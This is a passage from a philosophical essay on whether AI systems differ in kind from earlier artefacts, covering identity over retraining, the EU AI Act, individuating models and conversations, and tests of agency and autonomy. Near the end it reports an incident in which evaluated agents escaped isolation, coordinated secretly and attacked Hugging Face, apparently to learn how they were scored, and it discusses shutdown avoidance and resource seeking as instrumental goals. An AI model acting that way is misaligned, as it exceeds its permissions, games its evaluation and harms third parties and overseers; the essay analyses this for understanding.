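Ferrario's other reason is a comparison with a watch. Taking a watch apart leaves only a pile of gears, and he thinks that reassembling them produces a different watch made of the old parts. Likewise, he holds that a retrained system may share only its physical make-up with the original. He reaches the same verdict about a fitness app whose makers replace a biased model. He concludes that the old app did not persist, although tests show that the app has returned to its original level and its profile is unchanged, which makes it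 the same app by his own formula.

He could remove the contradiction by requiring the level to stay the same throughout the period, not just at the start and end. This rule would be logically sound, because if the level stayed the same from January to March and from March to June, it stayed the same from January to June. The July fracture detector would then be a new system, as the comparison with the watch suggests.

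That would still be hard to accept. Most people who have a watch cleaned believe they get their own watch back, even if the watchmaker took it apart. The example of the reassembled bicycle was meant to show that artefacts survive being in pieces, and an identity criterion for artefacts should either be consistent with that or come with an explanation of why it only seems true.

Ferrario's criterion also has difficulty with malfunction. A kettle with a burnt-out element is still the same kettle, and it counts as broken because it is supposed to boil water. On Ferrario's criterion, the fracture detector that met its commitment in January never later fails to meet it. Instead, it is replaced by a different system, which has the same commitment and has never met it. The hospital would more naturally say that it had one system all along, which worked badly for a month.

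The criterion also makes a system's existence depend on things outside it. Nobody altered the fracture detector between January and June, but by this criterion it ceased to exist because the hospital bought a scanner. An outside change can give something a new description without making it a different thing, as when a woman becomes a widow but remains the same woman.

These objections suggest that the level measures how well a system performs, not which system it is. Changes in level are still worth tracking because they show when earlier test results are no longer a reliable guide.

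### Rival products with equal scores

Ferrario accepts a surprising consequence of his criterion for identity at a time. In his example, two machines start sorting parcels onto tracks in a warehouse on the same day. They contain different models and cost different amounts to maintain, but they have the same techno-function, profile and level, so he concludes that they are identical as sorting robots. He adds that the warehouse's managers find this hard to accept.

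The managers have a point. The warehouse owns two robots, because if one catches fire, the other may go on sorting parcels, and a single thing can't both burn and not burn. The robots are of the same type, just as two copies of *Middlemarch* are separate books but the same novel.

Carrara and Vermaas used technological identity in roughly this way. They wanted to know whether experts would judge that two artefacts have the same principle of activity, though for most of their argument they preferred the stricter test of identical physical make-up. Two aeroplanes can pass either test and still be separate aeroplanes. Ferrario uses a test of whether two artefacts work in the same way to decide whether they are the same artefact. His criterion is easier to defend if "identical" means interchangeable for a certain purpose.

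An appendix to his paper extends the criterion to compare one system at one time with another system at a different time. If a rival's product went into use at the same time as the fracture detector and has the same profile, then on this general version the restored detector in July is the same artefact as the rival's product in January just as much as it is the same artefact as its own earlier self, because the definition has no condition that links a system to its own past but not to a competitor's.

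Equal scores don't make two AI systems interchangeable, let alone the same artefact. Suppose two fracture detectors are each wrong about 70 of the same 1,000 patients. They may be wrong about the same 70, or about two entirely different groups, in which case they disagree about 140 patients. A surgeon who has learned which kinds of X-ray one detector tends to misread can't rely on that knowledge with the other.

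The same is true of the detector after retraining. Its accuracy may return to exactly 0.93 with a different set of mistakes.

### New systems in European law

The European Union's AI Act requires answers to some of these questions. A provider must carry out a *conformity assessment* showing that a high-risk system, such as one for border control, meets the Act's requirements before selling it. If the system later changes, someone has to decide whether the assessment is still valid.

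*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, a 2026 paper by Ferrario, examines in detail the Act's concept of a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. According to one of the Act's recitals, a system changed in this way "should be considered to be a new AI system" and undergo a new assessment.

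A new purpose can therefore make a new system even if nobody changes the software. Carrara and Vermaas give the similar example of old flatirons that people now use as doorstops. On theories that tie function to current use, such an iron has become a different kind of artefact without any physical change.

The part about planning is philosophically stranger. If a provider describes a change in advance and has it assessed, the system remains the same one, but an unplanned change with the same result may make it a new system. By this standard, the ship of Theseus would remain the same ship after every plank was replaced if the shipwright had submitted a plan for the replacements beforehand.

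Ferrario tests the rule on a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease hits older people hardest, so the patients no longer resemble those in the training data. The provider retrains the model nightly for about a month, adds constraints to reduce unfairness between age groups, and adds explanations of what differences, such as being ten years older, would have given a low-priority patient high priority. The hospital's own engineers make further changes that the provider doesn't oversee. Accuracy stays stable. The provider says the system is the same, but many clinicians think it is substantially different and needs a full reassessment.

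Ferrario's criterion supports the clinicians. The fairness constraints and explanations change the system's profile, so it is no longer the same artefact, unless the provider had planned for such changes from the start. This is sensible, because the original assessment could not have covered features that did not exist yet. The case also shows why a profile is more useful than an accuracy figure, which would have missed the change.

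But the clinicians don't need the metaphysical claim. They want someone to test the system again, and a system can need retesting without having become a different system. Older drivers in many countries, for example, have to renew their licences even though they are still the same people. Ferrario thinks the Act implies a view about the identity of AI systems over time, but "new" may only be the Act's shorthand for requiring another assessment.

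His other case concerns whether two systems are the same at a given time, for which the Act has no general test. A vendor offers two face-recognition systems, A and B, to two airports. Both use the same open-source models and have passed the same tests of accuracy, robustness, safety and reliability. System A is faster, and the vendor charges far more for it. The authorities say the systems are the same, because passengers have to queue anyway, so the extra speed makes no difference. The vendor replies that A scores higher on its index of "system operational adequacy", which includes speed.

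On Ferrario's criterion, A and B are different systems if the profile includes speed as a commitment and A's level of speed is higher. If the profile leaves speed out, they may be identical. This makes the disagreement easier to locate, but it also gives an advantage to whoever writes the profile, since a vendor who wants to charge more can add a commitment that only the expensive version meets.

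Ferrario therefore recommends standard ways of reporting commitments and levels, so that auditors can compare products from different companies. Other European laws already have looser tests of sameness. The maker of a generic medicine need not repeat certain trials if it can show that its product is "essentially similar" to an authorised one, and the maker of a medical device can sometimes rely on data from an "equivalent" device. Ferrario finds these terms imprecise and points out that such tests apply to whole products, not to an AI system inside one. But they have the advantage over an identity criterion that a regulator can find two products similar enough to share test results without claiming that they are the same.

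### One set of weights and many conversations

Suppose a company runs one model for thousands of businesses. A bank instructs it to be a polite adviser, and a games studio instructs it to be a sarcastic pirate. Ordinary software is a good starting point for deciding how many artefacts this involves, because programs have existed in many copies for decades.

Nurbay Irmak argued in *Software Is an Abstract Artifact* (2012) that a program is an abstract artefact, distinct from its code, its copies and each run of it on a computer. He thinks someone creates it at a certain time and it can cease to exist, but it has no location. In *Computational Artifacts* (2018), Raymond Turner emphasises the specification, a description of what a program is supposed to do. If a program doesn't meet its specification, the fault is in the program. Two programs with entirely different code can meet the same specification.

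A model fits Irmak's account well. It has no particular location, but it came into existence at some point and would stop existing if every copy of its weights were destroyed. Giving it different instructions doesn't make it a different model, just as a spreadsheet program doesn't become two programs when two offices use it for different purposes. The bank and the games studio each have their own AI system, because an AI system includes the instructions and tools as well as the model. So there are two AI systems and one model, and neither count is more correct than the other.

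Recent work on language models starts from a different question. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, asks what a person is talking to in a conversation with one, and whether it has anything like beliefs and desires. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, ask which of the candidates, if any, would be a mind. Four have received most of the attention:

| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
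|---|---|---|
| Model | The architecture and weights, wherever they run | It behaves very differently in different conversations and does not change during any of them |
| Physical instance | A particular machine running the model | One conversation can pass through several machines, and one machine can serve many conversations |
| Virtual instance | The model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever machines | A company can switch models in the middle of a conversation |
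| Thread | A chain of virtual instances, each taking over the conversation from the one before | It can combine quite different models in one individual |

Identifying an AI system with the machine it runs on raises practical as well as philosophical difficulties. A data centre in New York may handle a user's first message, one in Texas the second and one in California the third, while each also serves many other people. If the user insisted that she was talking to a machine, she would have to say that she had talked to three machines.

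Chalmers prefers the thread, because it lasts as long as the conversation does. Beckmann and Butlin think this gives too little weight to what happens inside the model. As a model processes a text, it stores intermediate results for each fragment and uses them to process later ones. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the step after 100 fragments draws on 64,000 links to these results (8 in each of 80 layers for each earlier fragment). A different model can't simply reuse them, so Beckmann and Butlin think the virtual instance ends when the company switches models.

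This argument is partly a response to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights carry over from one step of a conversation to the next. In his view, that is too little for a lasting individual to exist, so the sense of talking to one persisting partner is an illusion. Birch can reply to the point about stored results that the transcript and the weights together determine them, so a server can delete them and the same model can work them out again. The stored results show how much a model does with a transcript, but it is less clear that they connect the steps in a way that Birch left out.

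Someone who only wants to count artefacts doesn't have to take sides. Software companies already distinguish a program from the computers that run it, a session from a program, and a user's saved work from all three. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* compares a conversation to the shopping cart on Amazon's website. Computers around the world maintain the cart, yet customers find the same items in it when they come back, and people still treat it as real. A conversation can persist in the same way as it moves between data centres.

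The cart analogy also applies, in part, to a change of model. If Amazon rewrites its software overnight, a customer still has the same cart in the morning, because a cart is essentially a list of items and the list is still there. A transcript can survive a change of model in the same way. But people want more from a conversation partner than a record of what they said, and the new model may continue the conversation quite differently.

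### What an update has to preserve

For ordinary software, the specification defines what an update must preserve. A bank that updates its interest calculator can check that the new version still gives the right figures. Nobody has written such a specification for conversation about anything, and retraining can change behaviour that nobody was thinking about. The shop owner wanted only friendlier emails, for example, but retraining changed the text messages too. A new version can therefore meet every commitment in its profile and still seem to its users like a different product. Many of the people who wanted GPT-4o back complained about its successor's tone, although the successor did better on most tests.

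Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, suggests that users in such cases recognise a character, meaning an organised set of tendencies to respond in certain ways. He compares it to the style of a guitarist such as David Gilmour. An experienced listener can recognise the style in an unfamiliar solo, and another guitarist can imitate it, so the style is real without being an individual thing. On this account, character is not an identity criterion either, because two different models could share a character and one model's character could change. Loi acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that people can recognise a chatbot's character once its name and favourite phrases are removed.

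Other software also raises puzzles about replaced parts, multiple copies and conversations spread over many machines. But only AI has given philosophers a serious reason to ask whether one of the candidates in the table might be a mind. If none is, the choice between the model and the thread is a matter of convenience, as it is with online shopping carts. If some are, the choice determines whether a company that runs one model for a million users has one mind on its servers or a million.

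The lack of a specification also separates trained models from most software, but not from every earlier technology. Some medicines, such as certain hormones and antibodies, come from living cells, and a rival manufacturer with its own cells can't make an exact copy. Even the original manufacturer has to compare the product before and after a significant change in its process. European regulators call an approved copy of such a medicine a "biosimilar", which means it is highly similar to the original and works as well, but is not exactly the same. Similarly, a company that retrains its chatbot can seldom claim more than that the new version is highly similar to the old one and works as well.

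## Whether AI systems are autonomous in a way earlier machines were not

Autonomy is a more obvious candidate than identity for what sets AI systems apart from medicines, kettles and other artefacts, but the word has several senses. *Operational autonomy* is the capacity to carry out a task without human direction at each step. *Adaptation* is a change in how a system responds, caused by what it has encountered. *Self-determination* is a stronger sense of autonomy, which requires the system to have its own goals or norms, not ones set from outside.

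Four examples illustrate how a machine can be autonomous in one of these senses but not another. They are a simple thermostat that turns a heater on below 19 degrees and off above 21, an airliner's autopilot that holds the height and course its crew entered, a chess program that judges positions by rules people wrote, and an AI agent, which is a language model that can use tools over many steps. Suppose someone asks the agent to repair a company's billing software, and it reads the files, runs tests and rewrites code until the tests pass.

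| Machine | Operational autonomy | Adaptation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Runs for years, on one task | None | None |
| Autopilot | Flies for hours, on a course the crew choose | Usually very little | None |
| Chess program | Plays whole games and chooses every move | Usually none, since its rules stay the same | None |
| AI agent | Works through many kinds of task, but often needs help | Changes its approach during a task, though its weights usually stay fixed | Disputed |

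The thermostat has the most operational autonomy of the four if we count only how long a machine works unattended. The AI agent stands out because people leave much more of its task unspecified. Nobody decided in advance which files it would open, whereas the thermostat's maker decided what it would do at every temperature. Johnson and Verdicchio meant this when they called a machine more autonomous the more of its course of action it determines while running. The chess program already has a good deal of autonomy in this sense, because its programmers could not have listed its moves beforehand.

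The European Union's AI Act uses only the weaker senses of autonomy. Its definition covers machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which a recital explains as some degree of independence from human involvement. A system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", but this is not required. It must serve explicit or implicit objectives, but they need not be its own.

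A thermostat would meet all these conditions. The Act excludes it by also requiring a system to infer from its inputs how to generate its outputs. The recital contrasts this with carrying out rules that people alone have defined. The European Commission's guidelines from February 2025 give a chess program with hand-written rules for judging positions as an example of software outside the definition. So European lawmakers relied on inference, rather than autonomy, to separate AI from earlier software.

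### An agent made of matchboxes

Several philosophers and computer scientists have proposed tests for whether something is an agent. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, describe a machine as having internal states and rules for moving between them. To count as an agent, it must have the three properties that van de Poel took from Floridi, but they define autonomy and adaptability more narrowly than he does. An autonomous machine can change its state without responding directly to its surroundings, and an adaptable machine's interactions can change its rules for moving between states.

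The thermostat is interactive, but it switches only when the temperature changes, so it isn't autonomous. It is adaptable only if turning the dial counts as an interaction that changes its rule. The autopilot and the chess program are more autonomous. A chess program, for example, can keep searching through positions while its opponent thinks. But neither normally changes its own rules.

The AI agent is interactive and autonomous by these definitions. Whether it is adaptable depends on the level of detail at which it is described. A user who watches the agent try a second repair after the first fails a test would say it has learned something, but an engineer who examines the weights would see that they have not changed and that the same formula was applied both times, with a longer text as input the second time.

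Floridi and Sanders expect this kind of disagreement. They apply their test at a *level of abstraction*, meaning a stated list of the features an observer considers. One of their examples is a machine the British researcher Donald Michie made from about 300 matchboxes in 1961. Each box stood for a position in noughts and crosses and held coloured beads that stood for moves. An operator drew a bead at random to choose the move, added beads of the same colour if the machine won, and took beads away if it lost.

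Someone who watches the matchboxes play a single game sees no learning. Over a tournament they improve, so they are adaptable and count as an agent. To an observer who also knows the instructions for moving the beads, they are following a fixed procedure and no longer count as an agent.

This test is a poor way to show that AI systems are new, because the matchbox machine from 1961 passes it at the right level of abstraction. Floridi's later claim that AI is a new kind of agency therefore needs support beyond these three properties.

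### Acting differently if actions had different effects

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as a valve would. Nobody would say the rock is trying to do this, partly because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a test, defining agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way.

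They illustrate it with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse heads left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up on the side it heads for with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are:

heading right: *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7

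heading left: *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.3

So the mouse should head right. If an experimenter puts the cheese mostly on the left, so that *q* = 0.1, the two chances swap. They also swap if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so slippery that *p* falls to 0.25, because the mouse then usually ends up on the side it was heading away from. Once the mouse has had enough trials to learn of either change, it will start heading left. This switch shows that it was heading right to get the cheese, and an experimenter can detect the switch without knowing anything about the mouse's mind.

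Kenton and colleagues apply their test to the thermostat. If someone replaced the heater with a device that cools the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room got cold, so it fails. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat passes when considered together with the process that created it. The same is true, they say, of most systems that learn by trial and error. Once its weights are fixed, such a system no longer adapts, but the training process would have produced a different system if actions had had different effects. They conclude that simple agents often derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

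An ordinary autopilot is like the thermostat. If a mechanic connected the controls backwards, it would steer the aircraft further and further off course. But some autopilots can adapt a little. In the 1960s NASA flew the X-15 rocket plane with a system that adjusted the strength of its commands to how strongly the aircraft responded, which varied enormously between thick and thin air.

A chess program chooses moves by working out their consequences from rules in its code. If the organisers of a tournament changed how knights move, the program would keep playing by the old rules until someone edited the code. Whether the program passes the test depends on whether that edit counts as telling it about the change or as rebuilding it.

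An AI agent does not have this difficulty. Suppose that a command which used to save a file now deletes it. The agent may notice that the file has gone and stop using the command, or its user may tell it about the change. Kenton and colleagues remark that it is easy to inform a person of such a change in ordinary language. The same is now true of an AI agent, even though its weights stay fixed. Some of the adaptation that only designers used to carry out now happens inside the machine while it is running.

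This is the best case for saying that current AI agents are autonomous in a way that most earlier machines were not. But by Adler's test the difference looks like one of degree, because there are intermediate cases. The X-15's autopilot could adapt to one kind of change, and an AI agent can adapt to many kinds, though not to all. For example, if the command deleted only old files that the agent had no reason to check, the agent would probably keep using it.

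Kenton and colleagues point out that the test's result depends on which variables a researcher includes. If she leaves out what a system is ultimately trained to increase, the test will label something that merely leads to it as the goal. The number of agents can also change with the level of detail in the model. In one common kind of learning program, a part called the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another part, the actor, uses those predictions to choose actions. A detailed model of this program contains two agents, while a coarser one contains only one.

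The test is more useful for identifying what a system is trying to influence. One proposal for making recommender systems safer is to reward them for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of for real clicks, which is meant to remove the incentive to change what users think. Kenton and colleagues show that this may fail. If engineers built the user model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommended content would change the model's predictions and therefore the recommendations. The system would still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

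None of this shows whose goal it is. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which bases its own definition on this kind of test, calls the resulting agency functional and notes that AI researchers generally set much looser conditions for agency than people apply to humans. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects that Kenton and colleagues, like several other groups, model agents from the outside, so what counts as an agent can vary with the level of agency an observer assumes. It argues that an account of self-determination has to begin with the system itself.

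### Organisms and watches

In section 65 of the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), Kant described what machines lack compared with organisms. In a watch, one part moves another, but no part produces another. Organisms can replace lost parts, repair themselves and reproduce, and a watch can do none of these things. A tree, for example, produces its leaves, which in turn keep it alive. Kant concluded that a machine has only the power to move, whereas an organism also has a power to form itself. He added that we have to think of organisms as if nature worked towards purposes, although we cannot know that it does.

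Machines have since acquired some of the abilities on Kant's list. Computer worms have been copying themselves between machines since the 1980s. In the late 1940s the neurologist Grey Walter built small wheeled robots, called tortoises, that returned to their hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low. But a tortoise that failed to reach its hutch only stopped moving, and would start again if someone carried it there. An animal's body breaks down without food, because the processes that maintain it need that food.

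In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turn this contrast into three conditions that a system must meet to be an agent: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

A system has *individuality* if it marks the boundary between itself and its surroundings. A clock doesn't do this. People decide what counts as part of it, because they want to tell the time. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that agents can't all depend on observers in this way, since an observer is also an agent and would need another observer to mark its boundary, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress by continually producing the membrane that encloses it.

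*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is the active source of what happens between it and its surroundings. The source of the energy does not reliably show whether a system is active. The wind supplies nearly all the energy when a bird glides, yet gliding is something the bird does. Measuring motion does not always help either, since someone who dives off a cliff follows almost the same path as someone who falls off it. The bird and the diver count as active because they change the conditions under which outside forces act on them, the bird by tilting its wings and the diver by jumping.

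*Normativity* means that the system regulates its activity by its own norms, which it can fail to meet. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they are not actions because she doesn't make them for any purpose. A planet can't fail to follow its orbit in the way that a bacterium can fail to find food. The bacterium's norms come from what it needs to survive, and nobody else has to judge that sugar is good for it.

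Something must meet all three conditions to count as acting. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten is an individual and the warmth satisfies a norm of its body, but the kitten is not acting because its mother is the source of the activity. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions.

The thermostat, the autopilot and the chess program do not meet the conditions for autonomy. People decide what counts as part of each machine and what counts as its failure, and none of the three has to act to stay in existence. Arguably, the autopilot partly meets the condition of asymmetry, because it uses the wing flaps much as a bird uses its wings, but it does so to hold a course that matters to the passengers and not to the autopilot.

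### Does having your own goals require a life to lose?

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions to large language models and conclude that the models are not autonomous agents. People and equipment, rather than its own activity, keep a language model in existence. It is also unclear where the system begins and ends, since it could be the weights, the text passing through them or the chips underneath. The standard it is trained to meet comes from outside, and it has nothing at stake in meeting it. It can often find its own mistakes when asked, but in their view it does not otherwise notice them.

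They are less definite about asymmetry. A plain language model only responds to its input, and they compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes to himself. But a model that reads its own earlier output partly determines what it will respond to next, and memory, planning and tools increase this influence. The AI agent repairing the billing software therefore comes closer than a thermostat to being the source of its own activity, but it still fails the other two conditions.

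Other philosophers set different thresholds for agency. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that if thinking is processing information about the world, it is hard to deny that language models are agents. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) count a system as an agent only if its past, its repertoire of behaviour and its surroundings always influence its actions and goals, and its actions and goals change those influences in turn. They do not require the system to be alive. They held that the best language models of the time were not yet agents, but that combining existing techniques for giving them memory and tools might produce one.

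The argument for giving self-maintenance so much weight is that a norm needs a source. A chess program has no needs of its own that a loss would frustrate, so losing is bad for someone only if someone cares about the result. A bacterium needs food to maintain itself, so a lack of food is bad for it whether or not anyone cares.

But people have many goals unrelated to survival, and some give up their lives for them. A hunger striker's goal is as much her own as anyone's. Barandiaran and Almendros reply that people maintain more than their bodies, because each person is also a network of habits that sustains itself through her actions. On this view, a philosopher who struggles over a paragraph is maintaining himself as a philosopher. Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) similarly traces a series of forms of autonomy from simple self-maintaining cells to human beings.

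This reply makes the theory more plausible, but it also makes machines harder to exclude on principle. If a network of habits can have norms of its own, such a network could perhaps exist in something that isn't alive. Barandiaran and colleagues accept this, since they hold that life is sufficient but not necessary for agency. A successful chatbot already stays in existence partly because of what it does, as GPT-4o did when customers asked for it back, but the company maintains it, just as a manufacturer keeps a popular kettle in production.

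Someone could try to build the missing stake into a machine. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an attempt, guided by the three conditions, to construct an agent on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. The paper claims only that the agent meets an economic precondition for normativity. If an AI agent had to earn the money for its own servers and stopped running when the money ran out, its income would matter to its continued existence roughly as sugar matters to a bacterium's. Yet people would still make and repair its parts, and a saved copy could start again years later, unchanged. The agent would be more like a small business than a bacterium, though much less like a watch than the thermostat is.

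### More than an instrument

Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish *automatic* systems, which carry out operations without human help, from *autonomous* ones, which also set their own norms. They classify language models as automatic, but do not infer that these are just another tool. They consider them an unusual kind of automaton that people can command in everyday language, and they call ChatGPT a "library-that-talks". Its output has the structure of purposeful activity because it learned from text that people wrote for a purpose, and further training keeps that output within limits that people find acceptable.

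Barandiaran and Almendros therefore reject Floridi's phrase "agency without intelligence" and suggest that the reverse is closer to the truth, since a language model gives people access to a collective human intelligence but has no agency of its own. Their view is close to that of Farrell and colleagues, except that Barandiaran and Almendros think something changes for the people who use the models.

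Philosophers who study how people think with objects usually take passive objects as their examples. In a well-known example by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, a man with Alzheimer's disease relies on a notebook as other people rely on memory. The notebook is useful because it stays as he left it. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025) argue that AI does not fit this model. They imagine someone at a conference searching for a word to describe a philosopher's writing. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and she adopts it as exactly what she meant. Like the colleague, and unlike the notebook, a program that completes her sentences as she types suggests words that she can adopt.

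Clay resists the potter and affects the shape of a pot, but the potter stays in charge because only she anticipates what the pot will be. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo compare generative AI to clay that starts to shape itself by predicting the potter's movements, using the history of pottery and everything she has made before. They call the result "midtended" because it lies between what a person intends and what she hands over to a tool. If they are right, the usual test of a good tool, that its user stops noticing it, becomes unreliable. For example, a tennis player might feel in complete control of a smart racket that was correcting her swing.

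Predictive text and spelling correction have done a little of this for decades, so there are intermediate cases here too. The claim is also about the combination of a person and a machine, and it does not imply that the machine itself has goals. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that "tool" describes every relationship people have with AI, even if AI systems are not autonomous in the strong sense.

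### Goals that people impose without meaning to

Willem Fourie defends a view closer to the ordinary one. In *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals*, he argues that AI systems are complex artefacts whose ends come from outside, through design, training and use. He then has to explain why researchers expect advanced systems to develop what look like goals of their own, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off.

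His explanation uses Aristotle's idea of *hypothetical necessity*: something is necessary if a certain end is to be achieved. Anyone who wants a house needs bricks or something like them, suitably arranged, though nothing in the nature of bricks makes them form a wall. Likewise, if developers train a system to complete long projects and then run it where computing time is scarce, getting more of it becomes a condition of success. The system can pursue more computing time without anyone specifying it as a goal and without having a will of its own.

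Fourie allows that other unwanted behaviour arises by accident, when the training data, a user's request and some feature of the network combine in a way that nobody foresaw. Aristotle's example of such a coincidence is a man who goes to market for some other reason and happens to meet someone who owes him money. Fourie concludes that people can't remove these tendencies as they would a bug and should manage them instead, for instance by giving systems shorter projects so that resources and survival matter less.

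This explains well how an artefact can appear to have a will, but "necessity" is often too strong a word. A house needs walls, whereas a system can usually finish a project without seizing computers, even if seizing them would help. When a system does seize them, the imposed end explains why this was useful, but not why the system took that route rather than a permitted one. A full explanation would also have to include what training had taught it to do and to avoid.

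A harder case is a system that learns a goal serving no purpose anyone gave it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes a program trained to collect a coin in a simple video game. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the program often ran past it to the end. It had learned to reach the end of the level, and did so competently, although its developers had rewarded it only for getting the coin.

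The origin of a goal cannot settle whether it is someone's own. A pianist's love of music may come entirely from her parents and teachers, and it is still hers. Fourie could say that the video game program's goal came from outside because the layout of the levels produced it, but if that is enough to make a goal imposed, human goals are imposed too. Whether a goal is someone's own seems to depend on whether she can reconsider it, whether it fits with other things she cares about, and whether her life goes worse when she fails. The program met none of these conditions. Fourie's conclusion about such a system is correct, but it depends on what the system lacks and not just on where its goal came from.

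### What the measurements show about autonomy

Much of the recent evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. It gives them tasks, mainly in software and research, and records how long skilled people need for the same tasks. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half its attempts. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025. In May 2026 it reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

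In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its figures for recent models by up to a fifth. It regards any figure above 16 hours as unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. A model with a horizon of 214 minutes still fails half of the tasks of that length. The tasks also have clear instructions and a definite way of scoring the result, which much office work lacks.

Time horizons are evidence of operational autonomy, and to some extent of adaptation, because an agent seldom completes a long task without changing its approach when something fails. AI differs from earlier machines in that one system can complete many different long tasks, with steps that nobody fixed in advance. Length alone is not new, since a thermostat does a job that would take a person all winter to do by hand.

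A small improvement in reliability can also greatly lengthen an agent's horizon. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that an agent following a recipe with 98 per cent accuracy can still ruin the cake. If each step succeeds 98 per cent of the time and any mistake ruins the task, the chance of finishing falls to a half after about 34 steps. At 99.5 per cent, it takes about 138 steps, roughly four times as many. The calculation is rough because real agents can correct some of their mistakes, but it suggests that a modest difference in degree may greatly change what people can delegate.

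AI agents still need a lot of human help with long tasks. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. This figure excludes failed tasks, so the agents must have completed fewer than half of all such tasks unaided. By this measure they have less operational autonomy than METR's longest time horizons might suggest, and much less than an autopilot has on its one task.

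None of these figures measures self-determination, because METR and OpenAI chose the tasks. An incident in July 2026 seems more relevant. During an evaluation of their hacking skills, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them had joined the attack.

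The incident is strong evidence of operational autonomy, because the agents coordinated a complicated operation that no person had directed and got past limits that people had set. No thermostat, autopilot or chess program has done anything similar. The incident also casts doubt on the claim that designers can always say what a machine will not do.

The attack is much weaker evidence that the agents had goals of their own. METR interprets it as mainly an attempt to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. This fits Fourie's account, since a system trained to score well has an obvious use for that information. The developers supplied the end, and the agents found a means to it that the developers would never have approved. Researchers could check this interpretation by adapting Kenton and colleagues' test. They would repeat the evaluation in a sealed simulation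 and change what the agents would gain from learning about the scoring. If the attacks stopped when that information became useless, the agents were after the score. If the attacks continued, researchers would have to find out whether the cause was a habit left over from training, like running to the end of the level, or an aim that the agents would keep adjusting their behaviour to reach.

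## What would follow if AI differed only in degree

A defender of AI can cite many precedents. Thermostats run unattended for years, an autopilot from the 1960s adapted to thin air, banks' cheque readers learned from examples, and nobody could fully explain Adrian Thompson's circuit. But even if such precedents covered every feature of today's AI systems, they would not by themselves show that AI systems are the same in kind as earlier machines, or that their dangers are of the usual sort.

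### Grains and heaps

One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. Repeat that step often enough, and it follows that a million grains are not a heap either. Philosophers call this puzzle the *sorites*, from the Greek word for a heap, and traditionally credit it to Eubulides of Miletus, who lived in the fourth century BC. Set out in full, it runs:

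1. One grain does not make a heap.
2. For every number *n*, if *n* grains do not make a heap, then *n* + 1 grains do not make a heap.
3. So a million grains do not make a heap.

The conclusion is false, so most philosophers look for the mistake in line 2, but they disagree about what it is. Timothy Williamson thinks a heap begins at an exact number of grains, although nobody can know that number. Others think that truth comes in degrees, so that each step is very slightly less than fully true, and over a million steps the small losses add up. On both accounts, a heap really differs from a grain.

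The argument from precedents has the same form. Its premises are that a thermostat is not a new kind of artefact and that one small improvement never seems to turn an old kind of machine into a new one. It doesn't follow that decades of small improvements can't have done so, because there may still be a real difference between the first machine in the series and the last.

Sorites arguments don't establish that AI differs in kind from other technologies. By Adler's test, a grain and a heap differ only in degree, because every number of grains in between is possible. But the example shows that a difference in degree can be large. A defender of the view that AI is just another technology can therefore still say that it differs "in degree", but can't use the word "only" to suggest that the difference is small.

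### Thresholds in physics

Small steps on one scale sometimes produce a sudden change on another. When a nucleus of uranium-235 splits, it releases two or three neutrons. Some split other nuclei, and some escape through the surface of the metal. Doubling the width of a uranium sphere gives it four times the surface but eight times the volume, so a smaller share of the neutrons escapes.

Let *k* be the average number of further splits that each split causes. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out, and the expected total from a single split is

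1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

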